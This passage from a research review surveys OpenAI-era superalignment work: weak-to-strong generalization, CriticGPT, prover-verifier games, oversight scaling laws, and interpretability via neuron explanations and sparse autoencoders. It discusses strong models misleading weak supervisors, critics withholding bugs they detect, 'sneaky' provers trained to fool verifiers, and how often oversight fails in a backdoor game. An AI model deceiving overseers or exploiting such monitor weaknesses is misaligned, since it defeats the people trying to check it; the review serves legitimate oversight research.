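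*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the superhuman case by using no supervisor. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. The method clearly beat human supervision at guessing an author's gender from a writing sample, a task language models do far better than people. The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and it performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart.

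This is the best evidence among these studies that a method can bring out knowledge people could not have supervised, but the example is narrow. Much of the text models learn from has a named author, so even this knowledge may not be entirely hidden.

Pretraining also seems to make the effect possible in language models. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) evaluated hundreds of saved versions of Pythia and OLMo models from different points in pretraining. The models began to outperform their supervisors only as pretraining went on. This success correlated with how clearly a model represented high-level concepts as directions in its internal activity.

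In their theory, success requires an informative supervisor and pretraining data that contains a detectable signal sufficiently aligned with the task. Under their assumptions, a student with no pretraining fails even with correct labels. Other theorists have derived weak-to-strong gains without pretraining under different assumptions, so pretraining is not necessary in principle. But if language models do depend on it, the leakage objection becomes more specific, because OpenAI's approach then needs pretraining to have made concepts such as "this code is safe to run" prominent even for code that no person could assess.

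### Whether the truth stands out

Weak labels usually fit more than one concept. A student might learn which statements are true, which ones its supervisor would believe, or which ones sound neutral, and it will tend towards whichever concept is most prominent in its internal representation. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual test datasets are too easy on this point. They built harder ones and used them to test two related approaches, unsupervised elicitation and training on easy examples only. They did not test weak-to-strong methods, but noted that these use confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they tested.

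In one dataset, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another dataset, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

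Unbalanced data also caused problems. The researchers trained detectors of malicious computer commands on sets in which either 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, as they might be in real use. Only one method, training on a separate set of easy examples, scored above 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

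Burns and colleagues had reported a similar weakness, with confidence losses giving poor results on highly unbalanced data. Their main version of the loss assumed that half of the answers are "yes", which nobody could assume when looking for rare sabotage in a superhuman model's work.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with statements of political value, which have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the values as on the mathematics. Combining several methods helped in some cases but did not reliably fix any of the problems. These failures are dangerous because they could go unnoticed. People would use such methods where they had no correct answers to check against.

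### Strong models that mislead their supervisors

Besides misunderstanding what people want, the student might behave well only where its supervisor can tell the difference. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines this possibility in OpenAI's set-up, where a strong model knows a great deal that its supervisor does not. In its example, the student learns an objective from cases the supervisor knows and should also apply it to amphetamine, a similar case the supervisor doesn't know. If the student behaved differently there, the supervisor would still consider it perfectly aligned.

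High PGR does not rule this out, because PGR is an average over test questions with known answers, and the student models in OpenAI's experiments had no incentive to deceive anyone. The validation and stress-testing parts of the 2023 plan are meant to find such behaviour.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warns that an explicitly misaligned weak model could pass its misalignment on to the strong model it supervises. This risk matters for a plan in which each aligned system supervises its successor. The researchers had no suitable dataset of malicious human labels and left the question to future work.

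### The assumptions behind the method

Burns and colleagues listed six assumptions behind an alignment plan based on their method. The studies discussed here partly test some of them, but experiments of this type could not settle others.

| Assumption | What the experiments say about it |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models are highly intelligent but have no long-term goals, so they are not deceptive from the start | Little: the weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy, not goals |
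| The concepts that weak supervision brings out stay reliable under optimization, or need only a little of it | Partly tested: Uzunoğlu and colleagues got good results with reinforcement learning, but on mathematics problems with definite answers |
| Concepts such as honesty are natural to future models and feasible to bring out | Mixed: *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* is encouraging, while Canavan and colleagues found that truth often stood out less than other features |
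| Somewhat superhuman models will exist for long enough before superintelligence to finish the work | Nothing: this is a forecast |
| Moderately superhuman models will be enough to solve alignment | Indirect: OpenAI's experiments covered large gaps, but between models |
| Nobody has to settle hard questions about human values first | Nothing: this is mainly a philosophical question |

On the fifth assumption, the researchers suggested that weak supervision might have to bridge a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in effective computing power, a factor of 10,000. Their own models spanned about seven orders of magnitude, but nobody knows how to express the gap between a person and a model in computing power. A small language model is also weaker than GPT-4 at nearly everything, whereas a person may understand a situation better than a model that far outperforms them at writing code.

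The last assumption covers only aligning a superhuman researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe. Critics doubted it because such a researcher would probably have to deal with philosophical problems at some point, and people would struggle to tell whether it had solved them. Whether those problems can be left until the researcher is aligned that well is still disputed.

### What outsiders did with the experiment

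The case for the paper rests more on its method than on its scores. Burns and colleagues pointed out that anyone can run the experiment with any two models of different ability, on any task that has known answers. It doesn't require access to the most advanced models, and results come quickly because it needs no human participants. A method that worked would also be useful immediately because it would reduce the need for human labels.

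Outside researchers took up the offer. OpenAI's grant programme partly funded *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which derives error bounds that depend on whether the student model can correct its supervisor's wrong labels and generalise to cases the supervisor does not cover. By 2026 researchers had produced a substantial body of theory and a range of new training methods, much of it at universities using open models. This is good evidence that OpenAI's original paper opened up a question that had been hard to study, and outside replication cost very little.

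Some later methods clearly improve on OpenAI's. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from a weak supervisor's internal activity whether its answer is correct, then kept only the answers that scored highest. This worked much better than OpenAI's simpler filter, which relied on the supervisor's confidence. On multiple-choice questions, student models trained on the filtered labels did about as well as those trained on correct labels in five of eight comparisons, and significantly better in one.

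The same team tried competition mathematics with a supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the test problems. Reinforcement learning on the supervisor's filtered answers raised a larger student's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, compared with 27.4% for training on correct answers. The filter accounts for little of this gain, since randomly chosen answers from the weak supervisor raised the score to 26.0%. The team also revived bootstrapping, using each trained student as the next supervisor, and reported gains that grew along the chain.

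These results are much better than OpenAI's, but the method is harder to apply to people. Its filter has to be trained on correct answers to a related task, and it became less reliable when the researchers moved it to a different type of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method also works so well with a weak model because it reads the model's internal activity, and nobody can read a human supervisor's thoughts in that way.

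Other groups worked on choosing among several weak supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the strong model starts with examples on which the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor without being told which one that was. The later proof by Li and Cai is a reason for caution, because a student model does not always learn most from the most accurate supervisor.

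*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) finds that the quality of both the questions and the labels matters. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies this idea to biological reasoning, selecting useful examples from unreliably labeled data to train models that score reasoning steps.

Other results were negative. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses training a strong model directly on a weak model's answers and having the strong model improve those answers first. Neither of these common approaches meets the paper's theoretical criteria for weak-to-strong generalization. Its experiment used three small open models to supervise GPT-3.5-Turbo on school mathematics. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a theory for simplified networks that also predicts when the student model will not improve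 at all. In a case chosen to rule out any gain, the simulated students did worse than their supervisors throughout, as predicted.

*Foundations of Large Language Models*, a textbook from early 2025, gives the subject its own section but says that no mature approaches exist yet. The filtering results have since weakened that judgement for tasks with definite answers, but have changed it little for the open-ended work that the Superalignment team had in mind.

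### Progress on the three requirements

Burns and colleagues expected a full solution to need substantial progress in at least three areas: analogous set-ups, scalable methods and scientific understanding. They did not claim to know what would count as a full solution.

The researchers wanted later experiments to remove the differences between their set-up and the real problem of supervising superhuman systems, or at least show that the differences were not severe. One proposal was to have children of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models and see whether the results looked similar. Others were to move from yes-or-no questions to complicated written work, and to add the reinforcement learning stage that the original experiments had left out.

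Later work has only partly met this requirement. It has made some progress on leakage and extended the method to step-by-step mathematics, but in the weak-to-strong experiments described above, the supervisor is still another model and the answers are usually easy to mark. Leaving people out made the experiment convenient, and therefore popular, but it also excluded the human errors on which the imitation objection depends.

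OpenAI's researchers wanted generalization with properties that could be checked without correct answers. The student model should be able to disagree with a wrong label, the intended concept should be natural to it, and its answers should be consistent with each other. The confidence loss was meant to encourage the first property, and unsupervised elicitation uses consistency directly. Both can still lead to the wrong concept, since a model can be confident and consistent about a statement's political leaning instead of its truth. Filtering by trust is more reliable but requires correct answers from a similar task. Some methods now work well in the experiment, but none of these studies shows one that would be safe to rely on beyond human ability.

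Scientific understanding has improved more. Researchers can now explain much more precisely why a student model outperforms its supervisor, which errors it inherits and what pretraining contributes. Most of the theory concerns simplified models, so it explains the general pattern better than it predicts what a particular language model will do.

It is harder to tell whether the method has worked when nobody has the answers. Burns and colleagues asked whether one could reliably estimate a student's errors without any labels. Li and Cai constructed two situations that look identical to a developer who lacks correct labels. In one, training on a given supervisor makes the student better than that supervisor, and in the other it makes the student worse. In the worst case, no procedure that uses only unlabelled data can tell the two situations apart better than chance.

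In their setting, a few correct labels can be enough to settle the question, and so can detailed knowledge of how the supervisors learned. For work that no person can judge alone, the correct labels would have to come from another source, such as people working with AI assistance.

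## Critique models and checkable answers: helping people judge AI work

Scalable oversight aims to help people judge AI work better, so that developers don't have to rely on how a strong model generalizes from flawed labels. The Superalignment team tested critique models and models trained to write solutions that are easy to check. Both experiments used human judges, unlike the weak-to-strong experiments.

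Both also rely on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike told Filan that this holds for alignment research too, since it is much easier to recognise a paper with a good idea and convincing results than to write one.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique quoting passages from the answer and commenting on what is wrong with each. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. It also exaggerated several minor issues in the same program.

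Ordinary RLHF is a poor way to train a critique model because it relies on people to spot errors, which is the task the model is meant to help them with. A contractor who can't find the bug in a program doesn't know whether a critique has missed it, and may be unable to check an obscure complaint. Many answers also contain no serious error. The researchers therefore had people insert bugs, so that there was a known error for a critique to catch.

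1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
2. The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code: three by models and one assembled from the contractor's own descriptions. The ratings covered whether a critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained trivial or invented complaints, and how good it was overall.
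3. The researchers used the overall ratings to train the critic with RLHF.
4. When the finished critic reviews an answer, a search procedure generates 28 critiques and selects the one with the best combination of reward model score and number of quoted passages.

The critic's reward therefore depended directly on predicted human approval and only indirectly on finding bugs. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary code was better, but they agreed more when they had a description of a planted bug, which made their approval a more reliable signal. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, although the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge for that comparison.

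Leike had described this type of experiment to Filan a year earlier. He liked that nobody needs to know the right answer to the original task, as long as they can be confident that the altered version is worse. He wanted a test like this for alignment research, where experts disagree about what is correct. He was less keen on having experts check the conclusions that non-experts reached with AI help. His team had tried giving non-programmers an assistant for finding problems in code, and the non-programmers "didn't even know how to ask the right questions".

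### How the critic compared with paid reviewers

The human reviewers came from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult manuals.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. Ordinary ChatGPT also did when prompted to write critiques, which means much of the advantage came from GPT-4's general ability. CriticGPT's special training helped further. By a rough extrapolation, a critic without it would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs.

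McAleese and colleagues also had contractors compare critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The comparisons covered both planted bugs and ChatGPT's own errors that a human rater had already noticed.

| Comparison | Type of error | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | Planted | More than 80% |
| CriticGPT against a human reviewer | ChatGPT's own | 62.8% |
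| Human reviewer with CriticGPT against a human reviewer alone | ChatGPT's own | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | ChatGPT's own | 62.7% |

The paper gives the last three figures a margin of 2 to 3 points either way, at an unusually low confidence level of 69%. All three would remain above 50% even if the margins were twice as wide.

The critic's lead over people was much smaller on ChatGPT's own errors, for at least two reasons. Most of its training used planted bugs, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among those bugs. ChatGPT's own errors were also easier for people to find, because a person had already found every one of them. The table therefore provides little evidence about the errors that matter most to scalable oversight, those that a model makes by itself and people overlook.

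Another experiment comes closer to that case. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

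The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a list of faults may persuade a reviewer to mark an answer down. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors in data that had passed human review, on tasks unlike those it was trained on. The result would be stronger if each error had been independently checked, but it is good evidence that the method found mistakes people had missed in practice.

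These results don't show that the critic exceeded the limits of human ability. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' poorer performance mainly to their writing shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They thought some people could surely outperform the models.

### Invented bugs and what the human added

CriticGPT made trivial complaints and invented problems less often than ChatGPT, but much more often than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues described the rate as still quite high. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), that contractors sometimes label an answer wrongly after reading about an invented problem.

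Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Developers can adjust this tradeoff by changing how strongly the search procedure favours length. The researchers didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing this would have required a separate round of RLHF for each one.

Reviewers working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that covered more of the serious problems than those of reviewers working alone and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. They started with CriticGPT's critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They mostly kept or deleted comments and added new ones less often. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so they helped mainly by filtering its comments.

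That role depends on telling real bugs from invented ones. In 2023, Filan had raised the concern with Leike that a critic trained on human ratings might learn to write critiques that merely sound good, and that people working with it would then get better at selecting such critiques. Leike called the concern important and valid, and proposed measuring the effect with a stress test like those in the 2023 plan. Planted bugs offer some protection, because the person who planted a bug will notice when a critique misses it, however persuasive the rest is. They offer less protection against a persuasive critique that reports a bug that doesn't exist.

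Leike had also suggested a way to detect a critic that notices problems without reporting them. Developers would train a copy of the model to classify answers as sound or flawed, a task that should draw on whatever the model knows. They would then compare the copy's accuracy with how often the model's critiques mention the flaw. A large difference, which he called the discriminator-critique gap, would mean the model was leaving out things it knew.

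McAleese and colleagues trained such classifiers and found them unreliable. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so the classifier was a poor measure of what the model could detect. The team left the question for future work and did not yet have a reliable way to check whether a critic was leaving out bugs it could detect.

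### A negative result on harder code

Most of the CriticGPT experiments measured the quality of critiques, but an appendix to the paper reports a more direct test of whether critiques help people reach the right verdict. The researchers took programming-contest problems that ChatGPT could solve only after many attempts, and paired a solution that passed the problem's automated tests with one that failed. Contractors were given a critique of each solution and had 20 minutes to decide which one had passed. They could not run the code.

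The critiques made no significant difference, and people's accuracy fell steeply as the problems became harder. McAleese and colleagues suspected that the comparison was uneven, because finding the solutions had taken a great deal of computing power and the single critique of each had taken very little. They also used an early critic without the search procedure, and did not investigate whether more computing power would help it.

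This explanation is plausible, and the result does not show that critics fail on hard problems in general. But the result deserves more attention than its place in an appendix suggests. The critiques stopped helping on work that takes a lot of computation to create and that people struggle to judge, and the planned automated researcher would produce work of that kind.

### Provers and verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that are easier to judge, instead of helping the judge. They call this property of the solutions legibility.

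In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI began with a model trained only to get the right final answer to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these solutions as when judging those produced after less training. The drop in their accuracy was largest on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

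Their remedy is a game between two models. The prover, a large model, writes solutions, and the verifier, a small one, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The prover is instructed to be either helpful, writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, writing incorrect solutions that convince it.

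The game is meant to produce completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover always solves the problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solution. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same type could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium of the game has both properties if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then gives its best response. The proof assumes a prover that could produce any solution. Real language models can't, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

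Each round of training has three steps:

1. The researchers train a fresh verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, using the known answers to tell them apart.
2. They train the prover against this verifier in both roles with reinforcement learning.
3. They add some of the prover's new solutions to the training data for the next verifier, so that a trick that worked in one round stops working in the next.

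The most effective reward depends on *V′*, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of a batch of solutions to the same problem:

- If *V′* is positive and the solution suits the prover's role, the reward is *V′*.
- If *V′* is positive but the solution does not suit the role, the reward is −*V′*.
- If *V′* is zero or negative, the reward is −1, whatever the role.

Suppose a wrong solution scores 1.5 above the average. The prover gets 1.5 points if it was in the sneaky role and −1.5 if it was in the helpful role. It loses 1 point for an unconvincing solution in either role.

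Another version of the reward, which put more weight on being correct or incorrect as the role required, worked less well. Helpful and sneaky solutions remained so different in style that a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspected that their verifier was learning to recognise the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the better reward, the styles were hard to distinguish by the last round.

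One of OpenAI's examples shows how the sneaky solutions changed. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly sets up the last step as 5 × 9 but gives the result as 36. One from the third round has Shawna as five times as old as Aliya and gives her father's age as 75. Every calculation in it is correct, so a reader has to compare it with the question to find the error.

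### Accuracy against checkability

Kirchner and colleagues tested the solutions on 75 human trainers, who had 45 seconds to judge each one and made about 16,000 judgements. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged the initial model's, although the trained prover solved substantially more problems.

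According to OpenAI, the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax and thought they might have overestimated it, because the prover's text had to serve as both its reasoning and its explanation. A separate model could instead turn messy reasoning into a clear proof. They also preferred that arrangement because training a model's reasoning directly might teach it to hide its intentions.

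A company might not accept such a loss in a chatbot that has to compete with others. Leike had argued to Filan that the loss would be easier to accept in an automated alignment researcher, because it would only have to be useful and trustworthy, and the alternative was to hire more people.

There is weaker evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot. It comes from a pilot study with ten trainers, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, but their abstract reports this finding alongside the main one without that warning.

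If the finding holds, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people. Such a model is a risk, but it could be useful for training critics. The researchers suggested using the sneaky prover to insert errors, which people had done for CriticGPT. Leike had wanted models to do this because their errors would be closer to those that AI systems actually make.

The verifiers became harder to fool. When the researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack them, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack after the initial round, while those with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The attacks were limited in length and variety, so a determined adversary might still have succeeded.

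The relative size of the two models also mattered. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust. Poorly chosen training settings may explain both failures. The researchers also suspected that a very weak verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. A method that works only within a certain range of size differences is less dependable for overseeing systems that keep getting stronger.

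### How far this carries towards superhuman work

The tasks in both papers are small. The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged about 300 to 400 tokens (word fragments), and the code evaluations included no multi-file programs. CriticGPT dealt with errors that a reviewer can point to in one place, whereas an important flaw in a research project may arise from several decisions that each look reasonable.

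Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train both models, though unlike Lightman and colleagues, they did not need people to label each step of a solution. They used one dataset of fairly easy, standardised problems and did not test whether the improvement in clarity carried over to other subjects. Open questions in alignment research have no answer key that could be used to reward the helpful prover.

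Time pressure is a more serious objection to the mathematics study than to CriticGPT. The trainers in the mathematics study could not use a calculator or scratch paper and were warned that they might not have time to read everything. Most adults could check these problems given a few more minutes. The study uses the time limit to simulate a difference in ability, but a hurried reader may mainly need a clear layout, which would not help someone who cannot follow the argument however much time they have. CriticGPT's reviewers had far more time and could run the code, so time pressure explains less of their performance.

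The case for the research is that people need help judging AI work long before it becomes superhuman. McAleese and colleagues argued that typical people already could not consistently evaluate language models' output without help. They expected models and critics to keep improving while human intelligence stayed the same. Their finding that larger models made better critics supports part of this prediction. Unlike a fixed group of unaided reviewers, critics could therefore become more useful as the work gets harder.

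The weakness in this argument is that the model producing the work improves too. If its work becomes harder to judge, a better critic improves people's verdicts only if its help outweighs the added difficulty. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving people better tools, or widen it by creating more work that needs checking. The framework does not predict which effect will be larger. Better tools may also go unused if a company decides that they are too slow or too expensive.

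*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures how well weaker AI systems can oversee stronger ones. It treats oversight as a contest and rates both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. It analyses nested oversight, in which each system helps to oversee a stronger one, much as the Superalignment plan intended. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in wargames. The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still.

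On the usual Elo scale, a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of contests. The comparison is loose because general ability differs from skill at these games, but it suggests that the overseers gained little from the design of the code game and wargames. In debate they had roughly even odds, which fits McAleese and colleagues' own caution that a single critique may be much weaker than an exchange in which models explain and challenge each other's claims.

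The overseers were AI systems, so these figures do not show how people with AI help would perform. But they make it hard to assume that oversight will keep up automatically as the gap grows. The low rate for backdoors matters especially for an automated alignment researcher, which would write a lot of code that its overseers had to trust. Even the 51.7% for debate would be far too low for a system that could do serious harm if its overseers missed a single deception.

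## Checking whether a model is aligned: its internals and deliberately misaligned models

Critics and verifiers help people judge a model's output, but not whether the model is only pretending to be aligned. The Superalignment plan called for validation and stress tests to check this.

Leike gave Filan a commercial reason for wanting good checks. He worried more about a system that is probably fine but that a few experts still doubt than about one that everyone agrees is misaligned, because nobody would release the latter. If holding back the doubted system costs a billion dollars a week and each new test is inconclusive, the pressure to release it keeps growing. His solution was to get very good at measuring how aligned a system is.

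The plan included two validation checks, robustness and interpretability, and almost all of the team's published work on them was about interpretability. Leike thought it would be "crazy not to try" interpretability, because researchers can read every value inside an artificial network exactly and change any of them. Interpretability is difficult because training makes a network efficient, but not necessarily understandable.

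### GPT-4's explanations of neurons

A neuron in a language model is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for each token of text. Researchers used to work out what a neuron responds to by reading examples themselves, which is hopeless for a network with billions of parameters. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. They applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model, in three steps:

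1. They ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded where each neuron was most active. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) gives the sample as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the neuron's strongest activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron. Working from the explanation, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token of ten excerpts, five with some of its strongest activations and five chosen at random.
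3. The researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

More than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which means that, by GPT-4's estimate, the explanation accounts for most of what makes the neuron strongly active. But the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same name, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and the method worked less well on larger models.

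Leike told Filan two months later that "in general, these explanations aren't very good". He attributed this to the difficulty of the task, since most neurons don't do anything a person would clearly recognise. He liked that the method could cover every neuron and that the scoring was automatic, which gave researchers something to improve. Scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its first explanation.

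Even the high scores overstated how accurate the explanations were. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they collected new sentences that fitted the explanation, and others that activated the neuron whether or not they fitted. The neurons were active on only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations, and only half of the examples that activated the neurons fitted the explanations. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. Within this group, explanations that GPT-4 scored higher were not more accurate.

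This is because ten excerpts rarely include the text that would expose a mistake. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Unless "2001" appears in one of the excerpts, the explanation can get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their explanations imply. GPT-2 XL can complete the phrase "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for a different year should change the answer. The researchers made such swaps and found little or no effect.

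This is a serious problem for validation. A developer who finds a "deception" neuron needs to know that it is involved in deceiving, not just that it tends to be active on text about deception. Leike's team had found a neuron that was active on text about Canada, and he told Filan that this was only a correlation until someone edited the text and checked that the neuron switched on and off as expected. OpenAI acknowledged that its method was a long way from revealing behaviour such as dishonesty.

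### Splitting GPT-4's activity into features

Leike also thought neurons were the wrong thing to explain. One neuron helps represent many concepts, and each concept is spread across many neurons. Gao and colleagues looked for a better unit with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the model's activity with a small number of active features. Each feature is a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activity across many neurons.

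Let *x* be the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point in the network, for one token. The autoencoder has *n* features, far more than there are numbers in *x*. It works as follows:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder, W_enc, gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The decoder, W_dec, rebuilds the activity by adding up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength, and b_pre is a learned offset. The loss L is the squared difference between the real activity and the reconstruction. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent. But because the autoencoder can use only *k* features for each token, the loss is lowest when each feature captures something that recurs in the model's activity. Researchers hope these recurring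 patterns are concepts people can understand.

Earlier autoencoders added a penalty to the loss for the total strength of all features, which pushes most of them to zero. That penalty also weakens the features that should be active, and developers have to adjust it by trial and error to get the sparsity they want. TopK avoids both problems by fixing the number of active features. At the same number of active features, it gave better reconstructions than the standard design, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder.

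Another problem with large autoencoders was that many features stopped activating during training and never recovered. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in the researchers' tests became "dead" like this. The researchers started training with the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder, and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest autoencoder, only 7% of the features were dead.

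That autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on the activity of one GPT-4 layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, over 40 billion tokens. One feature responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. The same researchers had been explaining neurons in GPT-2 in May 2023, so reaching a model of GPT-4's size within about a year was engineering progress.

### What the scaling laws imply

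Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes and found that the reconstruction error falls in a predictable way. For GPT-4, they fitted this formula:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k · log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted values are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activity. Only the first term depends on the number of features, and it shrinks as that number grows.

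For an autoencoder with 32 active features, going from about 131,000 features to about 16.8 million, a 128-fold increase, lowers the error from roughly 0.42 to 0.30. Under the formula, the error would still be about 0.20 with unlimited features. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 lowers that minimum only to about 0.18.

The researchers had not been sure a floor should exist. They suggested that some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure other than sparse features. A safety check can ignore noise, but if the activity has another structure, the autoencoder misses part of what the model is computing, and a bigger one would not help.

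Another trend is worse for the four-year goal. With the number of active features held constant, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error less. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features, which would be challenging even with the improved methods. A superintelligence would presumably need even more.

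### How good the features are

A low reconstruction error does not make features useful or understandable, so Gao and colleagues proposed four other measures. They ran most of the detailed tests on GPT-2 small, which takes much less compute to study than GPT-4.

| Measure | What it tests | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | How well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its own activity | GPT-4 did about as well as a model with 10% of its pretraining compute |
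| Probe loss | Whether single features track known concepts, such as sentiment, on 61 classification tasks | Features did better than the raw numbers in the model's activity |
| Explainability | Whether a simple text pattern predicts when a feature is active | Some features had accurate explanations and others had almost useless ones |
| Ablation sparsity | Whether removing one feature changes only a few of the model's predictions | Effects covered 10 to 14% of possible predictions, against 60% for the raw numbers |

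All four generally improved as the researchers added features. Allowing more features to be active at once made the features better at tracking known concepts and made their effects more specific, but it made simple explanations of them less accurate.

The first measure shows how much capability the reconstruction loses. This is usually reported by comparing the reconstruction with deleting the activity altogether, and the 16-million-feature autoencoder scores 98.2%. But deleting the activity wrecks the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate the pretraining compute needed for a model of equal quality, which was a tenth of GPT-4's. This second figure is much more informative for safety. The features partly miss whatever separates GPT-4 from a model trained with a tenth of the compute, and nobody can say whether what they do capture would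 include signs of misalignment.

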